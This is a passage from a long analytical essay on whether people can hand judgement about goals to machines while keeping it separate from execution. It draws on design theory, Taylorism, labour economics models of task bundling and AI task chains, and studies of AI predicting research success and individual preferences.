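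Schön's best-known example is a conversation between an architecture teacher, whom he calls Quist, and a student, Petra, who is designing a school on a slope. Petra can't make the shape of the building fit the land. Quist tells her to impose a geometry on the site anyway and see what happens, and begins to draw. As he steps the classrooms down the hill, he notices that the changes of level could form nooks of about a child's height. The nooks weren't part of Petra's original problem, but he decides they are worth having and continues the design from there. Schön says designers judge each move partly by whether they like its results, including unintended ones.

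Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, took the idea further in discussing "designing without final goals" in later editions of *The Sciences of the Artificial*. He compared long-term planning to painting in oils. The painter adds a patch of colour with one goal in mind, then sees the changed canvas and forms a new goal. City planners are in a similar position, since the people who live with the results will want things the planners can't foresee. Simon thought that what planners call final goals are really standards for choosing the conditions they leave to their successors. One sensible standard is to leave them plenty of options.

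An architect's brief can therefore change for good reasons even when everyone involved is competent and honest. But the school is a less clear example of changed aims than it seems. Quist presumably wanted children to enjoy the building from the beginning, so perhaps the drawing only showed him a new way to please them. An observer may not be able to tell whether someone has discovered what they always wanted or started to want something new.

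### Learning a fixed preference in rounds

Someone who believes in separation can use that ambiguity to defend their view. If people have fixed preferences but don't know what they are, work is a way to discover them, much as the board could learn the cost of a needless campaign by running one. But people don't have to do the work themselves to learn from it.

The economic adviser shows how this would go. Suppose the adviser would accept one extra percentage point of inflation to reduce unemployment by one point, but would refuse to accept three. The true limit lies somewhere between. A machine drafts a policy that costs two points of inflation, forecasts its effects, and asks whether the adviser would take it. Either answer halves the range. After n answers, the range has a width of

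2 / 2ⁿ

so five answers narrow it to about 0.06 of a point. The adviser has never stated a limit or drafted a policy, and the machine has never decided how bad inflation is. They take turns, but each keeps to one side of the line between judgement and execution.

Simon gave a reason to think many apparently unformed aims are like this. A person can attend to only a few things at a time, but holds in memory a huge number of facts and concerns that might turn out to be relevant. Any problem will therefore look badly defined, because the concerns come to mind only as the work reaches them. A client who always cared about noise but never mentioned it may object as soon as the architect puts the bedroom next to the road. Simon saw no reason why such problems should need a fundamentally new kind of AI.

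So the reply deals well with unknown aims, provided that another round is always possible. Rittel and Webber thought that for wicked problems it often isn't. A city can't build a motorway to find out whether it wants one, then remove it and undo its effects on people's lives. Drafts and simulations help, but only with the consequences that somebody thinks to include. Lindblom imagines a highway programme planned with defence, congestion and economic development in mind. Years later, with the roads already built, churchmen notice that people are out driving on Sundays instead of attending services, a consequence no one would have raised when reviewing the plans.

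The reply also works for many aims that nobody can write down, because people can often recognise what they can't describe, as Polanyi's witness does with the police pictures. Naur's two groups had much the same arrangement, in which group B proposed changes and group A reviewed them. Naur tells the story to show what documents can't convey, but he also reports that the arrangement was effective and that group B got the compiler it wanted, so for that job the people with the judgement were able to supply it to the people doing the work.

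The review worked because group A could immediately tell a good change from a bad one, and its members had learned to do so by building the compiler. Ten years later, the people making changes had no such reviewer. The reply therefore depends on the assumption that there will still be people who can recognise the right result when they no longer do the work themselves.

Each further round makes the estimate of the adviser's preferences more exact, but if the work can change those preferences, each round also makes the early answers more likely to be out of date. For example, an adviser who cared only about the total number of job losses might read the draft policies and start to care about which people lose their jobs. If there is a 10% chance of some such change between one answer and the next, the chance that five answers all reflect the same aims is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. For twenty answers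 it is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

The machine could give more weight to recent answers, and the two could go on taking turns, but there would no longer be a fixed aim for judging whether the machine had served the adviser well. The machine's selection of drafts would also matter. An adviser who first reads several plans about youth unemployment may end up with different priorities from one who first reads about pensioners' savings, and each may be satisfied with the final policy. Although the adviser made every choice in both cases, whoever selected the drafts helped determine those priorities.

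This suggests a way to tell preferences that change from preferences that are fixed but not yet known. If preferences are fixed and people answer carefully, they should end up with the same preferences whatever order they see the options in. If the order makes a lasting difference, seeing the options has probably shaped their preferences as well as revealed them. Experiments on whether people's criteria shift as they see results bear directly on this question.

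An economist could still defend the reply by making the payoffs depend on experience. The adviser would have one fixed set of preferences over every possible sequence of drafts, including what to want after reading about young people first. No behaviour could then be evidence against the theory. But nobody could write such preferences down or learn them in a few rounds, and they wouldn't determine which sequence of drafts the machine ought to show.

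### Whether people can reason about ends

A person's aim may change halfway through a project. If it changed because they were tired or swayed by a slick presentation, an agent working for them should perhaps keep to the original instructions. If they thought the matter through and reached a better view, the agent should follow the new instructions. The second kind of change is possible only if people can reason about what to aim for.

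Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about what contributes to ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, in his example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Read narrowly, this fits well with separating judgement about outcomes from execution, since aims come from elsewhere and all the thinking concerns how to achieve them. Aurel Kolnai disagreed in a 1962 paper called *Deliberation Is of Ends*, arguing that a person facing a serious choice is largely weighing ends against one another.

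David Wiggins offered a different answer in the 1970s. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, he argued that Aristotle's phrase covers what an end would consist in as well as what would bring it about. A doctor may be sure of wanting to help a dying patient but still have to work out whether helping means another three months in hospital or one month at home. Henry Richardson built on this in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). He argued that people reason about a vague end by adding detail, such as who should benefit, when and by what means. He considered an addition reasonable if, on reflection, it makes their ends fit together better.

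If Wiggins and Richardson are right, an aim can develop for good reasons even though no complete version of it existed beforehand. This counts against the reply from fixed preferences. It counts less against the broader idea that one party can judge while another does the work, because a doctor who has decided that a month at home is better can explain why and leave others to arrange it. But the doctor couldn't have decided this before knowing the patient's condition, and a hospital director couldn't have decided it for all patients in a written policy.

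Adding detail to an aim can also look much like carrying it out, as it did when the analyst chose how to count paused accounts.

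## The case that separation is possible but has a price

Firms routinely divide a job between two people without first settling where an aim ends and its execution begins. Some divisions cost more than others, so economists who study organisations treat the boundary between judgement and execution as a choice the firm makes, and they study what that choice costs and who bears the cost.

### The planning office

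The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor made the best-known attempt to separate judgement from execution. In *Shop Management* (1903) he argued that "all possible brain work" should move from the shop floor to a planning department. His *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) describes how, under this system, managers planned each man's work at least a day ahead and gave him written instructions on what to do, how to do it and how long to take.

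Taylor knew that planning offices cost money. At Bethlehem Steel he broke up the large gangs that shovelled ore and coal, and had clerks direct labourers around the yard individually. By his figures, the cost of moving a ton fell from 7.2 cents to 3.3 cents, even after he counted the wages of the clerks, the foremen and the men who timed the work. Historians have found that he embellished his more famous story about loading pig iron at the same works, so these figures deserve some caution.

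In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, attacked what he called the separation of conception from execution. He accepted that it was possible, since one person can carry out an idea that another conceived. But he thought workers lost the knowledge of their craft and the bargaining power that came with it, while managers used their monopoly of that knowledge to control every step of the work. He thought this was happening to clerks as well as machinists. Braverman also noticed that once the planning happens away from the work, an office has the continuing extra task of keeping a second version of the work on paper.

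Braverman took his explanation of why firms divide work from Charles Babbage, who pointed out in 1832 that a manufacturer who splits a craft into parts can buy exactly as much skill as each part needs. A craftsman who does the whole job earns a craftsman's wage even for the parts that need little skill.

Taylor mostly moved decisions about method into the office. The labourers at Bethlehem had never decided how much steel the company should make, so they had little judgement in the narrow sense to lose. His planning office is evidence that a firm can take specification away from the people who do the work, at least for shovelling. It is much weaker evidence about jobs where the instructions would have to cover cases nobody has met yet.

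### Weak and strong bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The firm can have AI assist a worker who still does both tasks, or it can give that task to AI and the other to a person. The choice depends on the cost of separating the tasks. In a *weak bundle* this cost is low, so AI takes over its task and the human job narrows. In a *strong bundle* the firm can't reassign the tasks independently, so AI improves the worker's performance but doesn't replace the worker.

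In weak bundles, the effect on employment depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Suppose a service takes ten hours of labour, AI takes over six of them at negligible cost, and the price falls in proportion to the labour. Sales must then rise to two and a half times their original level to keep everyone employed. They do if each 1% price cut raises sales by 1%. If it raises them by only 0.5%, sales grow by 58% and hours worked fall by 37%. Garicano and colleagues find the same kind of threshold, where AI replaces labour if demand responds too little to price. They argue that strong bundles protect both jobs and the workers' share of the revenue.

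That protection has limits. If an assistant lets a radiologist read scans twice as fast, and hospitals don't want more scans, they need fewer radiologists even though nobody has broken up the job.

In *The task is not the job*, an essay in Silicon Continent, Garicano explains that a bundle is strong partly because of the context a worker picks up along the way. For example, a customer may ring about a small bug and turn out to have a much worse problem with the account, so nobody could have known at the start which part needed a person. Wu spent time with a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own AI model for two years and still needed people to recognise what customers weren't saying. A senior manager there told him that switching back and forth between AI and people would take too much coordination.

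Doing one task can also make a person better at another. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient and read the notes reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. In Naur's story of the compiler, Group A's programmers could judge other people's changes for much the same reason.

When AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it is also hard to tell which of them caused a mistake, and banks, regulators and clients want somebody to hold responsible. An accountant who signs an audit faces legal liability that a bookkeeping clerk does not. But liability is a better reason to keep a person's name on the work than to have that person do much of it, since one accountant could sign at the end of a long automated process that used to employ twenty people.

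The essay's evidence comes from two occupations. Employment of US travel agents is more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years, because booking was easy to separate from the rest of the job. The agents who remain plan expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. The US still has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, although a 2013 study estimated their chance of automation at 94%. Official projections show their number growing by 5% through 2034, while the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks falls by 6%.

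These cases fit the theory, but they would be more convincing if someone had classified the bundles beforehand, because it's easy to call a bundle strong once the job has survived. The travel agents' pay might also have risen simply because the worst-paid agents left, and the accountants' growth is a forecast.

The customer count from earlier could be either kind of bundle. A firm can take the counting out of the analyst's job and lose almost nothing if the board always wants only cancellations counted. But if every quarter brings a new kind of customer who has only partly left, whoever does the count needs to know what the board is worried about, so the counting should stay with the analyst who briefs the board.

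### What the next worker has to reconstruct

In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), Joshua Gans, one of the economists behind the models of prediction and judgement, models what happens when work passes from one person to another. Tasks in the model differ in the expertise they need, and the most expert task in a job determines its wage. Adding easier tasks to the job therefore means paying an expert's wage for work that needs less expertise. But if the firm gives those tasks to someone else, whoever takes over has to reconstruct what came before.

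Suppose a lawyer costs $200 an hour and a paralegal costs $50, and either would take three hours to sort a client's documents before the lawyer writes the advice. The sorting costs $600 if the lawyer does it and $150 if the paralegal does. But the paralegal makes many small decisions about what matters while sorting, and the lawyer then has to work out what the paralegal set aside and why. Splitting the work saves money only if that takes the lawyer less than two and a quarter hours.

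Automating part of a job can either split the job or widen it. The job splits if the machine has standardised interfaces, meaning that its inputs and outputs come in a fixed form that anyone can use without knowing the background. For example, if software produces the customer count in a standard format, one person can prepare the records and another can brief the managers without sharing what they know. But if running the software properly requires knowing what the board means by "left", the analyst has to stay with it. In that case, a job in the middle of the expertise range widens in Gans's model, at least while the number of jobs stays the same.

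Gradual improvements in technology can move these boundaries a long way while saving firms very little money. If a firm has already put a boundary in the cheapest place, costs change little near that point. When costs rise with the square of the distance from the best boundary, a shift one-tenth the size saves one-hundredth as much. People's work can therefore change a good deal without much affecting the firm's accounts. Standardised interfaces, by contrast, can trigger a sudden reorganisation.

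A strong bundle can also save a senior job while eliminating a junior one. If the lawyer still deals with the client and gives the advice, and AI sorts the documents under the lawyer's supervision, the paralegal has nothing left to do. Future lawyers may also lose a place to learn.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans applies the idea to a hospital where a radiologist reads images and advises other doctors, while a separate technical role covers quality assurance and the oversight of AI models. If AI starts reading the images, the hospital could combine advising doctors and overseeing the AI in one broad job, or give each task to a specialist. The skills it rewards depend on which it chooses, even though the technology is the same. Gans warned in an earlier version of the paper that studies that hold jobs fixed can therefore misread AI's effect on wages.

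### Chains of AI steps

Giving work to a machine and taking it back also costs time. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person can check the result. AI can also pass its result straight to another AI step without a check. An unbroken run of AI steps is a *chain*, and a person checks only what comes out at the end. If the result is wrong, the whole chain runs again. The expected human time is

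t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time it takes to prompt the AI and check the last step once, and each q is the chance that AI gets that step right.

The paper includes a three-step example. Its numbers would fit the work of an analyst who gathers customer records, decides how to classify the unusual accounts and writes a summary.

| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes to prompt and check AI once | Chance AI is right | Expected minutes using AI for this step alone |
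|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather records | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Classify unusual accounts | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Write summary | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the analyst should do the first two by hand and leave the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. AI is bad at the second step, which takes the analyst only six minutes. Yet it is fastest to give AI all three steps, which takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes.

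To see why, suppose AI does the first and last steps and the analyst keeps the middle one. The work then passes from AI to the analyst and back. Checking the records before classifying anything takes the analyst as long as gathering them, and the total comes to 36.8 minutes. Letting AI do the middle step as well removes both handovers, and the time saved is checking time. (Demirer and colleagues use "hand-off" only for work that passes between two workers.) AI will often get the middle step wrong, but each failure adds only another four-minute check at the end. The result depends on the first step being slow. If someone else supplied the records, the analyst would do better to classify the accounts by hand, which would take 10.4 minutes in total against 14.8 for a chain of the last two steps.

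So AI may end up making a decision that a person would make better, simply because the steps before and after it suit AI. This result is worrying for judgement, but it depends on two assumptions that fit judgement poorly.

The model assumes that whoever checks the summary notices any earlier mistake in the chain, but a summary can read well even when it includes the wrong accounts. If the analyst catches all other errors but misses one in ten wrong classifications, about 19% of accepted summaries will contain a wrong classification. The average time will also fall from 15.6 minutes to 12.6 because the analyst sends less work back, so a firm that measured only time would conclude that its process had improved.

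The model also treats each attempt as independent of the last. The chain needs 3.9 attempts on average if the errors are random slips, but if AI has misunderstood what the board cares about, it will probably misunderstand it again on the next attempt. Somebody then has to find the misunderstanding and rewrite the instructions, and the four minutes don't include the time that takes.

The order of the steps matters too. The paper gives a second example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two good steps come one after the other, AI can do both with a single check, and the job takes 24.2 units of time instead of 28. If good and bad steps alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI. If aims take shape during the work, choices that need a person would come up throughout a job, as they did for Quist while he drew the school, and each one would break a chain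 of AI steps. A machine could still do the execution between those choices, but somebody would have to check each short piece, so it would save less time.

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined O\*NET's task lists with data on what people use Anthropic's Claude for. O\*NET doesn't give the order of tasks, so they used a language model to supply it. Tasks that people used AI for came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than when the tasks were shuffled randomly. A task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task next to it did, after adjustments for the type of occupation or activity. In 525 business processes whose order practitioners had recorded, people used AI less where the steps suited to it were more scattered. Among occupations, the estimates were too imprecise to show such an effect.

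This is decent evidence that AI use clusters. But a run of 1.45 tasks is barely a chain, and the data don't show whether anyone has stopped checking the steps in between.

### Combining what people and machines know

Separation also requires people and machines to fit their contributions together. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) models this with problems that each need two kinds of knowledge, where people are stronger in one and AI in the other. The paper doesn't name the two kinds, but they can naturally be read as judgement and execution.

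Suppose a person can handle the judgement in 90% of problems and the execution in 30%, while AI can handle 40% and 80%. If the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, the person can solve 27% of problems alone and AI can solve 32%. Under what Ide and Talamàs call superadditive communication, each can supply the part the other lacks, so together they solve 90% × 80%, or 72%. Under additive communication, neither can use a partial solution, so a problem gets solved only if one of them can solve all of it. The total is then 47%, because some problems are easy enough for both. The benefit of dividing the work this way depends on whether a person can pass on the judgement without also doing the execution.

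The same distinction determines what happens to pay when AI gets better at what people are good at. In one version of the model, machines do the work and refer the problems they can't solve to a person, whose pay depends on how often the person can help. Suppose partial answers combine, and the person can help with 60 of every 100 referred problems. An improvement in AI's judgement then removes only problems the person could have helped with. If it removes 20, the person can help with 40 of the remaining 80, or 50%, so pay falls.

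If partial answers don't combine, the person might help with only 30 of the 100 problems. Many of the 20 problems AI now solves by itself needed more skill in execution than the person has, so the person couldn't have helped with them anyway. If that is true of 18 of them, the person can now help with 28 of the remaining 80, or 35%, and pay rises. Pay is certain to rise in this case only if AI is far enough ahead of people in execution. When AI improves at what it already does best, pay rises under either kind of communication.

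The more easily workers who are good at judgement can combine their judgement with a machine's execution, the more they therefore lose when the machine's judgement improves. Ide and Talamàs note that studies of people working with AI typically don't distinguish between the two kinds of communication, so we don't yet know which one describes an ordinary office.

### If AI carries the context

Most of these difficulties arise because one person doesn't know what another knows. An AI system that had read every email, meeting transcript and draft on a project could brief the next worker in seconds, or do the work itself without a briefing. The difficulties of separation may therefore be temporary. The models give different predictions about what would follow.

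Garicano and colleagues see easier coordination as the main danger to workers. According to a Princeton summary of their argument, it would let AI take over more tasks, leaving only shells of jobs, and the extra earnings that workers get from holding a bundle of tasks together would collapse. However, their own account of what makes a bundle strong implies that this should not happen everywhere. Perfect memory would help with the phone call that turns complicated, but it would not provide a person who could be held legally liable.

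Gans finds that AI that only reduces the loss of context can change how tasks are divided between jobs without automating any of them. The lawyer example suggests that the lawyer's job would get narrower. The lawyer should do the sorting if reconstructing the paralegal's choices takes three hours, but the paralegal should do it if an AI summary cuts that to one hour. AI that holds the context itself would also depend less on the job-holder's knowledge, so automation should split more jobs and widen fewer.

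In the February 2026 version of their paper, Demirer and colleagues kept the cost of hand-offs between workers fixed, but they expected that lowering it would increase specialisation. By October they thought that lowering it could either increase or reduce specialisation.

The model starts from Babbage's point about paying for skill. A job costs the total skill it requires multiplied by the total time it takes. In one example, three tasks need 3, 1 and 2 units of skill and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. Three specialists would cost 9. Giving the first two tasks to one worker raises the total to 16, because that worker is paid for both skills throughout. But if handing off the first task takes its worker three hours and handing off the second takes half an hour, three specialists cost 18.5, and combining the first two tasks lowers the total to 18.

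If AI shortened every hand-off by just 7%, the specialists would be cheaper again. But AI also reduces the skill and time that workers need for their remaining tasks, so a broad job wastes less of their expensive skill. Nobody has measured the numbers that determine which effect is larger.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, if extra context lets people and AI combine partial answers where they couldn't before, they solve more problems together. If it mainly improves AI's own judgement, people's pay falls where people and AI can already combine partial answers and may rise where they can't.

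*The Demand for Coordination* (Dessein and Santos, 2003) gives a reason to expect broader jobs. Dessein and Santos point out that a firm can coordinate specialists by making them stick to rules, as Taylor did, or by letting them adapt to what they find and talk to one another. Adapting without talking goes badly, as it did at Kodak, where groups designing different parts of a camera made improvements without telling the others and the parts didn't fit. When communication gets easier, firms can give people more discretion. Those people then have more to coordinate, and one way to manage that is to put related tasks in the same job. Dessein and Santos were trying to explain why jobs had become less specialised as information technology made coordination easier, and that change is at least one precedent against the prediction of empty shells.

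Early data from freelancing fit their prediction slightly better. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compared job postings that involve AI with those that don't. The AI postings included 3.35 distinct tasks on average, against 3.19 for the others. Pairs of tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI made up 8.4% of the pairs in AI postings and 2.4% in the rest. AI postings also had fixed budgets about 52% higher for comparable kinds of work, but hourly rates only about 1.5% higher, so clients seem to be buying bigger projects rather than paying more per hour.

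But a posting that asks for AI skills is often a new sort of project, and new projects tend to combine things in new ways. Chin and colleagues didn't follow existing jobs to see whether they widened or split. A client's list of tasks also doesn't show whether the client or the freelancer decides what counts as done.

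## The case that machines can learn which outcomes matter

Board votes, editors' rejections and clients' complaints leave some record of what people cared about. If a machine can learn what matters from enough of these records, the division between human judgement and machine execution may be temporary. The evidence for this view goes back to the 1950s, when psychologists were comparing experts with formulas.

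### Experts and formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared professionals' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. The forecasts concerned, for example, whether a parolee would reoffend or a trainee would succeed. In all but one study, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues found much the same across 136 studies. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and professionals did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

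Another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, built a formula from the experts' own decisions. An admissions committee at the University of Oregon rated applicants for graduate study in psychology, and Dawes calculated how much weight it gave to test scores, grades and the quality of the applicant's college. The committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later opinion of the students, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The formula's correlation was 0.25. It probably did better because it applied the committee's usual weights to every applicant, while the committee's own weighting varied.

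But a formula that gave all three measures equal weight reached 0.48, much better than one that copied the committee's priorities, so a machine that learns from experts can also learn their mistakes.

Dawes thought the formulas still needed people to choose what to measure. Somebody had also defined a good student as one the faculty would later rate highly, though the department might have preferred students who went on to help patients. These studies are strong evidence that machines can take over prediction, but in every case people chose which outcome to predict.

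### Overrides as training data

The economic models of prediction and judgement assume that only people can judge. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) suggest how that might change. They define judgement there as an intervention that nobody can describe, because a machine could include anything describable in its prediction. But when a person overrides the machine, the override becomes data that the machine could learn from.

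Suppose a bank's software refuses a payment, and a clerk approves it because the customer has been with the bank for thirty years and would be insulted. The clerk may never put a figure on the insult, but after enough similar overrides, the software can predict when the clerk would step in and can approve those payments itself. Prediction has then replaced judgement in those cases. Agrawal and colleagues add that a firm could deliberately help the machine learn people's judgement, either by having it make more forecasts for people to react to or by withholding forecasts to see what people do unaided.

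They also give reasons why machines might fail to learn which outcomes matter. Some decisions are too rare to provide enough examples. A clerk who reviews 100 payments a day produces about 25,000 examples a year, while a board that votes once a quarter produces 40 in a decade, and its directors will probably have changed by then. Customers may refuse to share the information the machine needs. Workers who expect the machine to replace them have a reason to sabotage its training.

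### Tests on research ideas

Scientists use "research taste" to mean a sense of which problems and methods are worth pursuing. This judgement is convenient to test because published papers record what researchers chose to do and how it turned out.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave language models descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards. The descriptions left out the results, and the models had to pick which idea had worked better on a set of standard tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose correctly about half the time. After fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task) and with a tool for finding related papers, it chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

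Wen and colleagues also gave 45 of the pairs to 25 researchers, with five people judging each pair. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs and the fine-tuned system was right on 29. Counting only the person who had done best on each topic raised the human score to 27, still two pairs below the system's.

The system learned from results alone. Adding written reasoning to its training did not improve it, so it resembled Polanyi's witness, who can pick out a face but can't say how. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small fine-tuned models that beat much larger ones at a similar task and could also give coherent explanations. Such explanations would help a manager who has to approve the choice, although they may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

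These systems learn to predict which method will score higher. They don't have to decide whether anyone should try to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to teach a model what researchers value. They define the impact of a paper p as all the citations it can expect to receive:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

where cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t and E means the expected value. In practice they used the citations that papers had already received. They trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to say which paper in each pair had more.

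The best trained model was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 81.6% without that training. The trained model did equally well on papers from the year after its training data ended, so scientific fashions apparently didn't change enough in a year to matter. Although it had trained only on citations, it also picked the paper with the higher peer-review score in 88.5% of 611 pairs, so it seems to have learned something fairly general about what researchers admire.

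The model had an advantage over a person choosing a project because it read the abstracts of finished papers, which usually include the main results. Tong and colleagues also trained a model to propose new ideas, and its ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, as judged by three other language models. Nobody carried out the ideas, and the three judgements may not have been independent. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, cites an experiment in which nine AI judges made such similar errors that they provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

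Judging proposals for work that nobody has done yet is a harder test. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. They had the researchers discuss their disagreements first, and kept only strong preferences. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the resulting answers 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would do that well about one time in 25.

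Models do worse still when they have to come up with the proposals. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and measured how much these overlapped with the papers that people published in 2026. Those papers don't overlap much with one another either, so Zhong and colleagues used that overlap as the human level. The models' overlap with the papers was 18% of that level.

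An unusual proposal might be better than what people published, so eleven reviewers scored 96 AI proposals and 96 of the human papers without being told which was which. The proposals averaged 39 out of 100 overall and the papers 49. For expected success, the averages were 50 and 71, and the gap was widest for proposals that resembled no human paper. The reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have affected their scores. Most of the six models were small or cheap, and the best, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged 47 overall, so stronger models might well close the gap.

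Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is turning a research direction into a concrete approach, rather than finding the direction. If so, the models would be better at choosing what to work on than how to do it, the reverse of what people usually expect. But the models covered the field's directions well only when somebody assigned them topics. In the area they checked, the human papers addressed 200 distinct tasks. DeepSeek's model addressed 192 when it received topics and could read earlier proposals, but only 36 when it chose freely.

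Recognising a good idea is easier than producing one, which explains part of the difference between these results. Even recognition isn't reliable, though. Zhong and colleagues cite *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that AI judges rate unsound ideas as sound. Ho and colleagues rebuilt 1,099 proposals from conference submissions and used the reviewers' soundness scores as the standard.

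### Anticipating one person's wishes

A research community's taste is an average over thousands of people, but a lawyer or an architect has to anticipate what one client wants. Joon Sung Park and colleagues came closer to that task in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model, and had the model answer a long social survey as that person would.

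The model matched participants' survey answers about 69% of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the model was 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. That is impressive after a single conversation, but such surveys mostly ask about attitudes people already hold, while a client may have no opinion about a contract clause until the lawyer drafts it.

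### An algorithm whose main ideas came from AI

In November 2026, the computer scientists Khanna, Putterman and Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, a result for which they and an AI model had swapped the usual roles. The paper gives a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cheapest cable route joining a group of towns. The method's running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers already had a method that fast, but it relied on random choices, and the best method without them was very slightly slower.

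The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says this was a huge open problem for decades, and that his wife spent about two years on it. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the three as saying that the AI model 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They say their own part was to verify the work carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

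This is a clear counterexample to the belief that machines do the mechanical steps and people do the thinking. It is much weaker evidence that machines can decide what matters, because computer scientists had already wanted this algorithm for decades and agreed on what would count as finding it. Coming up with the ideas was therefore part of execution, even though it was the most creative part of the job.

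The work people did included some judgement, because anyone who simplifies a proof has to decide what its readers need. People may not do the checking for much longer. Aaronson reports that on the same day Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a well-known conjecture in the theory of computation, and that both came with formal versions for the proof-checking program Lean. That conjecture dates from the 1970s, so people had chosen the goal there too.

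### Predicting a wish and having the right to decide

Suppose a model has read ten years of the subscription company's minutes and predicts that the directors will approve the win-back campaign. Even if it is right, the company has no campaign until they vote. If they vote against it, the failed prediction would not show that the directors had made a mistake. They can change their minds on the day, and they will have to answer to shareholders for the result.

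Hill draws a similar line, treating authorisation as a separate step from evaluation and judgement. In that step, somebody with the right to commit the organisation's money decides that the grounds for acting are good enough. The argument is conceptual, with no new experiment, but it explains why one of these activities could come to require very few resources while the others did not.

Hospitals already separate predicting what a patient would want from having the authority to decide. When a patient is too ill to speak, doctors often ask a relative to choose as the patient would have chosen. David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in 2006 and found that these stand-ins predicted the patient's wishes correctly 68% of the time. Bioethicists have since proposed software that would predict a patient's wishes from data about similar patients. A family might welcome a forecast that was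 right 80% of the time and still object if the hospital acted on it without asking them.

However, the relative is supposed to serve the patient's aims, and much professional work also serves someone else's aims. The analyst who decides whether to count paused accounts has no authority to decide what the company cares about, and can only try to work out what the board would want. Solicitors, architects and civil servants regularly make similar guesses. If a machine's guesses are more accurate, it hardly matters that the machine has no aims of its own, because the analyst's own aims weren't supposed to count either.

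The people in charge can also grant authority. Directors let staff spend up to a certain sum without asking, and they could set a similar limit for a machine while remaining answerable for what it did. Hill accepts that a policy can authorise actions in advance, so that nobody has to approve each one. Unlike a machine, though, an employee can be dismissed for guessing badly, and so has a good reason to ask when unsure.

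This reply doesn't cover every profession, since some professionals owe duties to people other than their clients. A machine that predicted its client's wishes perfectly would make a bad auditor, because some clients want a clean report on bad accounts.

The experiments mostly do not address the objection about standing. Meehl's formulas and Wen's system predict results that someone had already decided mattered. The models that Tong and Baig tested come closer to judgement in the narrow sense, because they must match a community's view of what is worth doing. None of these tests required a machine to set an aim where people had no settled view for it to learn. The objection gives no reason to think that a machine would choose badly, and it would apply even if every forecast were perfect.

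A machine with records from hundreds of companies could probably decide how to count paused accounts at least as well as the analyst. If the directors had never considered how much a loyal customer matters to them, the machine could show them what other boards had wanted, but they would still have to decide whether they wanted the same.

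## Experiments on whether people know their criteria before they see results

People can hand over their criteria once and for all only if seeing results doesn't change those criteria. Dewey and Lindblom argued from everyday examples that seeing results does change them. More recent experiments test this by asking people to grade the output of AI systems, sometimes more than once.

### Criteria found by grading

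For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine people who build products with language models grade a model's attempts to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. Participants marked outputs good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen suggested criteria and wrote automatic checks to match their grades. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked out those criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift*.

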